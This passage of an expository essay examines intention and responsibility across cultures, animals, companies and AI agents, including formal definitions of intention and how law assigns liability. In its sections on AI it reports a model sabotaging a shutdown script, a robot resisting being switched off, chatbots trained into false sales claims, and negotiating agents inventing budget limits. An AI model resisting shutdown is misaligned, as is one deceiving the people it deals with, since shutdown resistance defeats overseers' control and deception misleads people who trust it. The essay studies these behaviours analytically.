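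Barrett and Saxe propose that people everywhere give less weight to mental states when they judge a whole group, when the act was dangerous in itself, or when they care more about restoring peace than condemning anyone. Some apparent differences over intention may be differences over what counts as reasonable care. People who depend on scarce water, for example, may think nobody should put anything in a well without being certain it is safe, and so blame someone who poisons it by mistake for negligence. Village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea illustrate how the purpose of a judgment affects the weight given to intentions. For a first offence they arrange compensation without considering intentions, but they send serious or repeat offenders to state courts, which require evidence of intent.

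In their 2026 review, Kupfer and colleagues similarly conclude that cultural differences come from adjustments of a shared psychology. They cite the Turkana, cattle herders in East Africa, who discuss whether a man left a raid out of cowardice before they punish him for desertion. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far, though it is easier to show that every society sometimes considers intentions than to predict when it will.

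### What disagreement can settle

Disagreement between Yasawans and Californians about accidents does not show that both are right, or that there is no right answer. Both groups might be mistaken. The people in the study do not seem to have considered morality a matter of opinion, since no society excused the man who sincerely believed that hitting a weak person was good.

The variation across societies weakens arguments that rest on strong intuitions. McMahan defends the moral importance of intention partly because it explains many firm beliefs. If such beliefs depend on whether a person grew up in a clan, their firmness is weaker evidence that they are true. But the same applies to a firm belief that results matter, so the variation does not favour consequentialism.

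These experiments were also not designed to distinguish consequentialism from double effect. Like the story of Grace's coffee, the story of the well changes both what the agent expects and what he aims at. To separate the two views, researchers would have to ask people in these societies about cases like the two bombers.

Some clans prevent feuds by paying compensation for every death. That may be a good reason to pay, but, as with modern strict liability, it does not mean that a man who killed someone by accident is to blame.

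## Whether animals, companies and machines have intentions

Yasawans and Californians disagreed about how much a man's intention should count, but nobody in those experiments doubted that he had one. With a dog, an oil company or a computer program, we first have to decide whether it has intentions at all. That depends on what having an intention requires, and philosophers have set very different standards.

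### Reasons, plans and predictions

Anscombe began with three ordinary uses of the idea of intention: people state intentions for the future, act intentionally, and do one thing with the intention of bringing about another. She connected these uses by holding, as O'Brien notes in *Actions and questions*, that intentional actions are those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application", the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. A man sawing a plank can answer that he is making a table. If he does not know that the plank belongs to Smith, he has no reason to give for sawing Smith's plank, so he is not doing that intentionally. Anscombe also thought that someone acting intentionally knows what he is doing without having to observe himself to find out.

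The American philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions are plans, usually incomplete ones. A woman who intends to visit her sister on Friday has stopped weighing whether to go. She now has to work out how to get there, and she turns down other invitations for that day. She could strongly want to see her sister without doing any of this. AI researchers have adopted Bratman's account, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mentions another of its features, that agents keep track of whether they are succeeding.

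Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, required less of an agent. His "intentional stance" is a method of predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires, then working out what it would be rational for it to do. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counts anything that this method predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". For example, someone playing against a chess program does better to assume that it wants to protect its queen than to trace the current through its circuits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. But Dennett himself thought that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs.

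The table shows how the three standards apply to a dog, a company and an AI agent. An AI agent here is a program that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks in many steps. These programs are now usually built on language models.

| Standard | Dog | Company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for reasons it could give (Anscombe) | Cannot give any, though Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions | Its officers give reasons on its behalf | Gives reasons fluently, but they may not be why it acted |
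| Holds a plan that guides later choices (Bratman) | Doubtful | Yes, in its budgets and strategies | Yes, as far as it keeps to a plan |
| Is best predicted as having beliefs and aims (Dennett) | Yes | Often | Often |

The dog may have a reason for acting but cannot put it into words to answer Anscombe's question, whereas the AI agent can give an answer whether or not it has a reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats what models report about themselves as weak evidence. People invent reasons too, but a woman who gives a false reason for crossing the road still normally knows that she is crossing it. It is unclear whether an AI agent's account of its own actions is based on any such knowledge.

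Dennett's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. The usual reply is that we can predict its behaviour just as well from its wiring, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. Dennett thought there was no sharp line between a thermostat and a person, and that as behaviour becomes more varied, it becomes harder to predict without attributing beliefs and desires.

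### Intentions and moral motives in animals

Anscombe's teacher, Ludwig Wittgenstein, wrote that a cat stalking a bird shows the "natural expression" of an intention. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, explains that Anscombe agreed the cat has an intention but denied that its movements express one, because expressing an intention requires language or some other convention. In her own example, a bird lands on a twig to peck at some seed and gets stuck in bird-lime, a glue that trappers use. The bird intentionally landed on the twig but not in the glue, just as the man did not intentionally saw Smith's plank.

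The bird cannot describe what it is doing, so people have to do it, and some philosophers worry that this makes its intention a human fiction. Martin Gustafsson responds by relying on what is good for birds of its kind. Richter replies that observers can often simply see what an animal is trying to do, even when it is bad for the animal, as when a dog tries to eat chocolate. This seems right about the chocolate, but other cases are less clear. A dog that bites a child reaching for its bowl may have meant to hurt the child or only to keep its food, and the bite may look the same in both cases.

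If animals can have aims, they can also fail to achieve them. A dog that snaps at a postman and misses has made a failed attempt, but a dog that accidentally bumps powder into a cup has not. Long-range plans are rarer. In 2009 Mathias Osvath reported that Santino, a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo, gathered stones before visitors arrived and later threw them at the visitors. Gathering stones in advance comes much closer to Bratman's standard than snapping at a postman.

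Mark Rowlands argued in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that some animals act from moral motives, although they are not responsible for what they do. Besides moral agents and moral patients, he recognised "moral subjects", beings that can act for moral reasons. On his view, a dog that comforts a crying child because the child is distressed could be a moral subject without deserving praise. In a 1964 experiment often cited in this debate, Jules Masserman and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a chain that delivered food but also shocked another monkey. Most of the monkeys avoided pulling it, and one went without food for twelve days.

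A Kantian objection is that a motive is moral only if the agent can step back from it and decide whether to act on it, which animals apparently cannot do. Rowlands answered that stepping back gives people less control than they suppose, because they may have no more control over their second thoughts about their feelings than a dog has over its feelings. He imagined a man who is reliably pained by other people's suffering and moved to relieve it, but who never examines these feelings. Rowlands thought the man's kindness was a moral motive because it responds reliably, and not by luck, to something that really is bad. He thought the man would be responsible, however, only if he also understood what he was doing and could evaluate it.

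This is convincing about the man, since few people would call his kindness amoral. It is less certain that the monkeys are like him, because they may only have disliked the sight and sound of another monkey's pain. A better test would hide the other monkey while letting the first one know that the shocks continued. A monkey that wanted only to avoid seeing and hearing the pain would start pulling the chain again.

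### What a company can believe

Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can have its own reasons, distinct from those of its executives. It has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. His example was three Gulf Oil executives voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. One might vote yes in the hope of promotion, and another because he was tired of arguing. But if they followed the company's procedure and carried out its policy of seeking profits, Gulf joined the cartel for profit, whatever they privately wanted. French later based his account on Bratman's theory, which suits companies well because many follow written plans for years.

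Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's view can differ from its members' views. This was their answer to the objection that a sentence like "Gulf wanted profits" is only shorthand for what people at Gulf did. Suppose three directors agree that their company should fit a smoke filter to its factory if and only if the smoke harms the neighbours, a filter would stop the harm, and the company can afford one.

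| | Is the smoke harmful? | Would a filter stop it? | Can the company afford one? | Should it fit one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cora | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the board votes on all four questions, it contradicts itself, because it accepts every reason for fitting a filter and then refuses to fit one. It can avoid this by voting only on the first three questions and accepting what follows. The company then holds that it should fit a filter, although no director thinks so. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses it alongside group minds. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that treats all members and all questions alike can give complete and consistent answers for every combination of opinions.

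They concluded that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right, even though it consists only of its members. The example shows that nobody can discover the company's view by asking each director whether to fit a filter. It does not show that the company has a mind, since a spreadsheet could calculate the same result from the votes. The directors' aims still matter, because if Ana realises where the vote is heading, she can prevent the filter by saying that the smoke is harmless. Anyone who wants to know what the company will do next should therefore study both its procedures and its directors.

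### The robot and the spilt drink

Computer scientists have looked for a definition of intention that does not depend on language or on having a mind like ours. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not need to act as it does were that outcome going to happen anyway. They assume the agent has beliefs about what causes what and assigns a score, or "utility", to each way things could turn out.

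A hypothetical delivery robot can take a narrow corridor or a wide one. If it takes the narrow one, it will arrive early but knock someone's drink off a desk. A hurried version of the robot gets 10 points for arriving early and 4 for arriving late, and loses 1 for a spill. A messy version gets 4 points whether it arrives early or late, and gains 5 for a spill. A third version is rewarded for both, with 10 points for arriving early, 4 for arriving late and 5 for a spill. All three take the narrow corridor because it earns more points.

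| | Hurried robot | Messy robot | Robot that wants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Wide corridor | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wide corridor, if the drink would spill anyway | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Wide corridor, if it would arrive early anyway | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Wide corridor, if both would happen anyway | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| What it intends | Early arrival | The spill | Both |

The hurried robot would still take the narrow corridor if the drink were going to spill anyway, because the wide one would then score only 3, so it does not intend the spill. If it were going to arrive early anyway, the wide corridor would score 10 and the robot would have no reason to avoid it, so it does intend to arrive early. The messy robot intends the spill and not the early arrival. The hurried and messy robots resemble the tactical bomber and the terror bomber, respectively.

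The definition has to consider sets of outcomes to handle the robot that wants both. Guaranteeing only one of its aims would not make the wide corridor as good as the narrow one, so testing one outcome at a time would imply that it intends neither. Let U(a) be the expected score of the chosen act a, and U(b | O) the expected score of an alternative b if the outcomes in a set O were fixed as they would have been under a. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in O if U(a) ≤ U(b | O) for some alternative b, and no smaller subset of O meets this condition. For the hurried robot, guaranteeing both outcomes would make the two corridors equally good, but guaranteeing early arrival alone is enough, so the robot does not intend the spill.

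This identifies what the agent is trying to affect, but not which result it wants. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended result is the best one the agent thinks possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that the agent may have no influence over that result. Suppose that on some days a porter delivers the robot's package at once, whichever corridor the robot has chosen, and this earns the highest score. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the robot intends the porter's instant delivery and not its own early arrival. Ward and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if the outcome were guaranteed only when the robot's choice makes a difference. Under this test, the robot intends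 to arrive early on days without the porter.

Their definition also counts means as intended. A robot that resists being switched off before it has fetched the coffee intends to stay on, because it would not need to resist if someone guaranteed that it would stay on. Like the doctrine of double effect, the definition does not count foreseen side effects, such as the hurried robot's spill, as intended.

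The mathematics does not remove the closeness problem. In Thomson's Loop case, a bystander diverts a trolley so that hitting one man will stop it. If the model treats hitting him and his death as two events, she intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it treats them as one event, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say one event is appropriate if she cannot even imagine hitting him without killing him. This is reasonable, but it relies on a judgment about the bystander that the formula does not supply.

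Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, what a person intends also depends on which alternatives the act is compared with. In another of their examples, a man can save George, or save both Tom and Jim and ruin his new shoes. He saves George. He intends only that if the alternative is doing nothing, but if the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to spare his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want the definition to give the second answer, so they allow the comparison to include what society considers the moral choice. This means part of the moral judgment is made before the intention is calculated.

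### Testing for intentions from outside

Researchers usually can't observe an AI system's beliefs and scores directly, so Ward and colleagues propose testing its intentions by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. They apply this test to a program trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in the program's path, the program still went to the end, so getting the coin was not its aim. A program trained with coins in many places did adapt to where the coin was.

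They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When they told it to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. If the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. GPT-4 therefore met their test for intending the user to say "banana", but not for "apple".

In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues think the mention of C-4 may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Language models are generally hard to test this way, because the sentence that guarantees an outcome may also change how the model interprets the situation.

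The behavioural test provably agrees with the definition of intention if the system chooses the best option whatever researchers change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. No real system always does this. The test is also easy to pass. Even a thermostat passes, because it switches off the heating if someone else warms the room. The test is therefore better for working out which aims to attribute to a system than for deciding whether the system can have aims at all.

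### Whether language models have aims of their own

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have intentions. His argument depends on "intentionality", philosophers' term for the way a thought is about something. The term is broader than "intention". A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog, and means something to her. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's words are like the thermometer's reading.

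Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires commitments, and that a being can have commitments only if its thoughts mean something to it and it can regard its actions as its own. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure then selects one. The same question can therefore produce different answers, but he points out that random selection is not choice. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

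Keshet is right about randomness, but this does not show that a model never chooses. An operator can turn the randomness off, and any weighing of options would happen when the model calculates the probabilities. He also says that models learn to predict human text and that sampling plays no part in training, which is incomplete. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. This does not prove that a model has aims, but aims could develop this way.

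Keshet's reply to functionalists is weaker still. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role inside a system, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about what happens between input and output. Freire and colleagues describe a model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. Freire and colleagues still find no strong evidence that current models have genuine intentionality, partly because a state can carry information about the world without the system understanding it.

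Evidence that AI agents keep to their goals bears more directly on Bratman's standard. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then pressured them towards a different one. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal while processing more than 100,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, though every model drifted somewhat. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay report that agents kept pursuing their objectives through a series of failures and developed negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. Under their functional view of intention in law, courts can treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without deciding whether the system has a mind.

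A goal that stays in an agent's instructions is easy to keep, and Keshet could say that it belongs to whoever wrote them. But employees also get many of their goals from other people and still intend to carry them out. Goals that nobody assigned would be stronger evidence of intention. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model, while working on maths problems, often sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. In Ward and colleagues' terms, o3 may have intended to stay on only as a means to finishing them.

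These findings make it reasonable to say that some AI agents have intentions in Bratman's and Dennett's senses. They do not refute Keshet's conclusion, which is about responsibility. A model could, like Rowlands's dog, have aims without being responsible for them, although nobody has shown that a model feels anything, as a dog does. It is a separate question whether a lack of intentions would justify judging models only by outcomes.

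### Defining deception

If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a coat is waterproof when it is not, the chatbot has lied under the traditional definition only if it intended to deceive. Ward and colleagues note that some researchers have defined lying by language models without mentioning intention, because they thought the idea was too unclear to apply. Researchers also disagree about whether deception requires intention.

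Biologists often define deception by its effect on the receiver and its benefit to the sender. Some female fireflies imitate the flashes of another species and eat the males that respond, and a biologist can call this deception without asking what the firefly intends. Peter Park and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar definition for AI, in which deception means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Ward and colleagues (2023) instead defined deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe.

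If the chatbot is repeating an error in the stock list, it has misled the customer but not deceived her by Ward's definition. If it has the correct list and makes the claim to convince her, it has deceived her if she believes it, and has tried and failed if she doesn't. These three cases correspond to Grace's accident, her successful harm and her failed attempt. Park's definition also excludes a single honest error, because it requires a systematic pattern of causing false beliefs for some purpose other than telling the truth.

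The definitions give different results for a chatbot that a shop has trained on its sales. Saying "waterproof" led to more purchases, so training made the word more common, whether or not the chatbot keeps track of which coats let in water. Park's definition counts this as deception, while Ward's requires evidence about the chatbot's aims and beliefs. To test its aims, the shop could see what it says to a customer who already believes the coat is waterproof. If the chatbot drops the claim and talks about the colour instead, it was probably making the claim to produce that belief. If it repeats the claim anyway, the phrase may be only a habit. To test its beliefs, the shop would also have to check whether the chatbot treats the coat as waterproof elsewhere, for example when someone asks what to wear on a wet walk.

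The customer gets wet in either case, so a definition based on effects is enough for the shop to see that it has a problem. The chatbot's aim matters more when the shop tries to fix the problem. Correcting the stock list will stop the false claim if the chatbot was repeating an error, but a chatbot that aims to create whatever beliefs sell coats may switch to another false claim, and the shop will have to change what it rewards the chatbot for.

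## How the law treats harm done by animals, things, companies and AI

Courts dealt with oxen, carts and trading companies that caused harm without any clear intention long before they heard cases about chatbots. Lawmakers have tried punishing the animal or object, confiscating it, and making the owner or maker pay. These rules differ in whom or what they judge and in who bears the loss, and the party judged is not always the one who bears it.

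### The ox that was known to gore

When an ox gores someone, Exodus 21, in the Hebrew Bible, makes the owner's punishment depend on whether he already knew that the ox was dangerous.

| What the ox killed | The owner had no warning | The owner knew the ox gored and did not keep it in |
|---|---|---|
| A free man or woman | The ox is stoned and the owner goes unpunished | The ox is stoned, and the owner dies or pays a ransom |
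| Another man's ox | The two owners share the price of the live ox and the carcass | The owner replaces the dead ox and keeps the carcass |

An ox that kills a person is put to death whatever its owner knew, so its fate depends on the outcome. The owner is judged by what he knew and what he did about it. If he knew the ox was dangerous and failed to restrain it, he was reckless in the terms of the Model Penal Code, even if he wanted no one to get hurt. When an ox with no history of goring kills another ox, neither owner is at fault, and they split the loss. If the live ox sells for 100 shekels and the carcass for 20, each owner gets 60.

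The Babylonian laws of Hammurabi, from the eighteenth century BCE, make almost the same distinction but do not require the ox to be stoned. An owner paid half a mina of silver if his ox killed a free man after the local authorities had warned him about it and he had neither blunted its horns nor controlled it. Otherwise the victim's family had no claim. The historian J. J. Finkelstein thought the Bible added the stoning because an ox that kills a human being has upset the order of creation, in which people rank above animals.

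The rabbis of the Mishnah considered what an ox was trying to do when it killed someone. They required a court of 23 judges to try the ox, as for a person facing a capital charge, and they spared an ox that was attacking another animal and killed a man instead. They also spared an ox from the arena, because the verse refers to an ox that gores, not one that people goad into goring. The arena rule rests on the wording of the verse, so it is weak evidence that the rabbis thought an ox could be guilty.

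### Surrender, trial and forfeiture

Under the Twelve Tables, the Roman code of about 450 BCE, the owner of a four-footed animal that did damage had to compensate the victim or hand over the animal. Lawyers call handing it over noxal surrender, from *noxa*, Latin for harm. Romans applied similar rules to wrongs by slaves and by children under their father's authority. Surrender limited the owner's loss to the value of the animal. If a goat worth five coins smashed a jar worth fifty, the owner could give up the goat and owe nothing more.

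Under Roman law, the victim sued whoever owned the animal at the time of the lawsuit, even if someone else had owned it when it did the damage. If the animal died before the suit, the victim lost his claim. Oliver Wendell Holmes took these rules as a sign that victims had originally wanted revenge on the animal itself, and that payment began as a way of buying the animal back. The jurist Ulpian, writing in the third century CE, denied that the animal had done anything wrong, because it had no reason. Roman lawyers still paid attention to the animal's behaviour. If a horse kicked someone because a third person had hurt it, the victim had to sue that person instead of the owner. If two rams fought and one died, the dead ram's owner had a claim only if the other ram had started the fight.

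Roman owners had to pay whether or not they knew the animal was dangerous, which is closer to judging by outcome than anything in Exodus. An owner could usually hand over the animal instead of paying. Roman magistrates removed that option for people who kept bears, lions and other dangerous animals where the public usually passed, and made them pay double the value of any property damage.

From the thirteenth century onwards, courts in France and some neighbouring countries tried domestic animals for killing people. The owner was not the defendant and usually lost only the animal. In 1386 the authorities at Falaise in Normandy hanged a sow for mauling a child to death. At Savigny in Burgundy in 1457, a court condemned a sow for killing a five-year-old boy but had no proof that her six bloodstained piglets had helped her. Their owner would not vouch for their future conduct, so the court gave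 them to the local noblewoman. Church courts also brought proceedings against rats, weevils and other pests. They could order the pests to leave and then curse them.

Some medieval writers found the trials absurd. The thirteenth-century French jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir objected that animals do not know good from evil and cannot understand why they are being punished. Aquinas thought it pointless to curse animals for their own sake. Historians have suggested that the trials helped a community recover from a horrible death, or let a local lord display his right to order hangings. The treatment of the piglets suggests that the judges wanted proof of what each animal had done, but it does not show that they cared what the animal had intended.

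In English law, when a person died by accident, a coroner's jury valued whatever had caused the death, and the owner forfeited the thing or its value to the Crown. The forfeited thing was called a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", because the king was supposed to spend the money on charity. The jury decided what was forfeit by looking at what had moved. According to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, if a man died falling from the wheel of a stationary cart, only the wheel was forfeit. If the cart ran him over, the owner also lost the cart and its load, since their weight made the injury worse.

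In law the owner's conduct did not matter, but juries often set the deodand at a few pence when they blamed nobody and at a large sum when they disapproved of the owner. Deodands grew larger with the arrival of railways. After a Great Western train hit a landslip near Reading in 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave the families of people killed by another's "wrongful act, neglect or default" a right to sue. The money now went to the families, but they had to prove that somebody was at fault.

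### Dog bites

English and American judges made a dog's owner pay for a bite if he knew the dog was inclined to bite. This is roughly the rule in Exodus, except that it did not require stoning. Its common name, the "one free bite" rule, is misleading because an owner could be liable for a first bite if he knew the dog had snapped at several visitors. An owner who knew of the danger was liable even if he had tied the dog up carefully. Keepers of wild animals are strictly liable, as Gervais and Nay note.

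A victim can seldom prove what a dog's owner knew, and most American states have passed statutes that remove the need to prove it. In California, the owner is liable even if the dog has never shown any sign of viciousness. In Germany, the keeper of a pet is liable regardless of fault, but a farmer can avoid liability for harm done by a working animal by showing that he took proper care. England still requires proof of the owner's knowledge in most cases involving ordinary dogs.

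Even under the strict rules, liability depends on more than the bite. The Californian statute protects people in public places or lawfully on private property, so a burglar cannot rely on it, and many states reduce or refuse compensation to someone who provoked the dog. Like a careful manufacturer, an owner may have to pay without being to blame.

A court may still have the dog put down. In England, a court deciding whether a dog is a danger to the public considers its temperament and past behaviour, and whether its owner is fit to be in charge of it. This resembles a judgment of character, but the court uses it to predict what the dog will do rather than to blame it.

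### What a company knows and intends

Courts convict companies of crimes, including crimes that require a guilty mind, so they need a rule for deciding whose mind counts as the company's. In American federal courts, almost any employee's can count. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), managers in a railway's traffic department had arranged illegal rebates for companies that shipped sugar. The Supreme Court held that Congress could attribute the managers' acts and intentions to the railway, because they were doing the job the railway had given them. The railway had to pay $108,000, and one of the managers, Fred Pomeroy, had to pay $6,000.

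American courts have sometimes gone further and added together what several employees know, as Gervais and Nay mention. Suppose one bank clerk knows that the bank must report large cash withdrawals and another knows that a customer has just made one. A court taking this approach would treat the bank as knowing that it has a report to file, even if neither clerk knows this. List and Pettit's three directors also produced a view that none of them held, but they did so through a procedure for combining their votes, whereas the two clerks may never have spoken to each other. The bank is probably at fault for a lack of care rather than for what it knew, because it had no system for putting the facts together.

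When deciding whether a company was at fault, English courts traditionally looked only at its most senior people. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but a customer found only full-price packets because the shop manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco could escape conviction if the fault was "another person's" and the company had taken reasonable precautions. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that a shop manager was not senior enough to count as Tesco, so he was "another person" and Tesco was acquitted.

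The English rule favoured large companies. A supermarket chain delegates checking the shelves to hundreds of managers, whose mistakes did not count as the company's, while the owner of a corner shop probably checks them himself. Parliament has since widened the group of people whose intentions count. A 2023 statute made companies liable for fraud and other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within his authority. The corporate manslaughter statute of 2007 requires no intention. A company is guilty if the way its senior management organised its activities played a substantial part in a gross failure of care that killed someone.

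In both countries the company pays the fine, so the cost falls largely on shareholders. Most of them neither knew about the offence nor intended it, and they are often not the people whose state of mind the court examined. Holding the organisation responsible may still be the best way to make it supervise its staff.

### Objective standards for AI

Existing legal theory is enough to decide the simplest AI cases. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this. When Moffatt brought a claim, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal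 did not have to decide whether the chatbot had tried to mislead him.

Other rules depend on intention, and a company might escape them by having a program do what an employee used to do. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to prevent this. The law can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or the law can judge by an objective standard whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably, even where a human defendant would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose. Where the law already holds people to a stricter standard than reasonableness, that standard still applies when they use AI. For example, a firm that uses AI to manage clients' savings as a trustee would owe them the same high level of care as a human trustee.

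Ascribing intentions is the more doubtful of the two. American law already treats people as intending an injury if they knew their actions were substantially certain to cause it. Ayres and Balkin's presumption for AI goes further and covers results that are merely foreseeable, which include many ordinary risks. Under it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's hurried robot would count as intending to spill the drink, although by their definition it intended only to arrive early. The presumption may be useful when nobody can tell what a program was aiming at, but it gives the wrong answer when the aim is known.

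In Ayres and Balkin's main example, someone asks a language model to list another person's crimes, and the model invents both the crimes and the dates. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation, such as a senator, has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model does not investigate a story before publishing it.

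The senator would therefore have to show that the model's designers were negligent. Ayres and Balkin would require designers to take reasonable care in choosing training material, build filters, test the model and keep it up to date. Designers should also warn users that the model may invent things, but a warning would not excuse a careless design. If one company trains the model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each company's duty depends on its part in the process.

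The person who typed the question has intentions, so the ordinary law of defamation mostly applies to her if she publishes the list. Ayres and Balkin add that she acts with actual malice if she wrote the prompt to get damaging material about the senator, whether or not it was true. Even without that purpose, she should know that a model may invent crimes when someone asks for them, and she should check before she posts anything. The law judges the model's makers by their care and its user by both her care and her intentions, but it does not judge the model itself.

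Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the senator would find it easier to sue an AI company than a newspaper, because he would need to prove only carelessness. They accept this because, they argue, programs have no liberty to protect. But he would get nothing from the designers if they had done everything they reasonably could, even if the list was entirely false and hurt him badly.

ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against him, partly because it found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, given its efforts to reduce such errors and its warnings to users. The judge reasoned that holding the company at fault simply for releasing a model that makes mistakes would amount to strict liability.

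Ayres and Balkin treat copyright similarly. Damages in the United States can reach $150,000 per work if an infringement is wilful, and a program without intentions cannot infringe wilfully. Ayres and Balkin would instead let a company defend its use of copyrighted works as fair only if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as using filters that block long passages from the training data.

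### Treating AI conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay think that Ayres and Balkin concede too much by starting from the premise that AI systems have no intentions. Gervais and Nay argue that judges have never needed to find intentions inside a mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the seller of a farm insisted that he had signed the contract as a joke, but a Virginia court enforced it because his words and conduct reasonably suggested that he was serious. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional on the same basis.

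They suggest that courts consider five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps to a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is.

Gervais and Nay apply the idea to negotiation. In one of their experiments, two AI agents bargained over a software licence 100 times, one trying to keep the price down and the other to raise revenue. The agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent does this to a real supplier, which lowers its price as a result. Under the law of agency, a company is generally liable for false statements that its human representatives make within their authority. Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to the program, so the company could not defend itself by saying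 that no human meant to deceive anyone.

They distinguish this from making the program a legal person, which the European Parliament suggested in 2017 for the most sophisticated robots. A legal person can typically own property, sue and be sued. Treating a program's conduct as intentional gives it none of these abilities, and the law can do so for one rule without doing so for others. The purchasing agent's false statements might count as intentional in the supplier's claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial. Gervais and Nay do not want courts to find that an AI system had a guilty mind, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. A prosecutor should look instead at whoever deployed it. A manager who knew that the agent tended to lie and still used it without safeguards may have been reckless.

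The comparison with animals partly supports Gervais and Nay. Legislators have never needed to decide what a dog intends before making its owner pay for the harm it does. Gervais and Nay add that AI systems differ from animals because engineers design them for particular objectives, which makes their conduct easier to trace to human choices. That difference is smaller than it sounds, because people have bred and trained dogs to guard and attack for thousands of years, and developers often cannot explain why a model did what it did.

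Of their five factors, initiative and persistence are at least evidence that a system has aims. The other three are not evidence of this; a chatbot, for example, is no more likely to have intentions when children use it than when adults do. Gervais and Nay would accept this, because they do not claim to discover what happens inside the machine. But calling conduct intentional has legal consequences, since by their own account courts allow fewer defences against intentional wrongs and may add punitive damages. If the difficulty is that a victim cannot prove what happened inside an opaque system, changing the rules of evidence would be more direct.

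### Defects and manipulation in EU law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer has to pay compensation when a defective product kills or injures someone, including by medically recognised psychological harm. The duty also covers damage to private property and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally.

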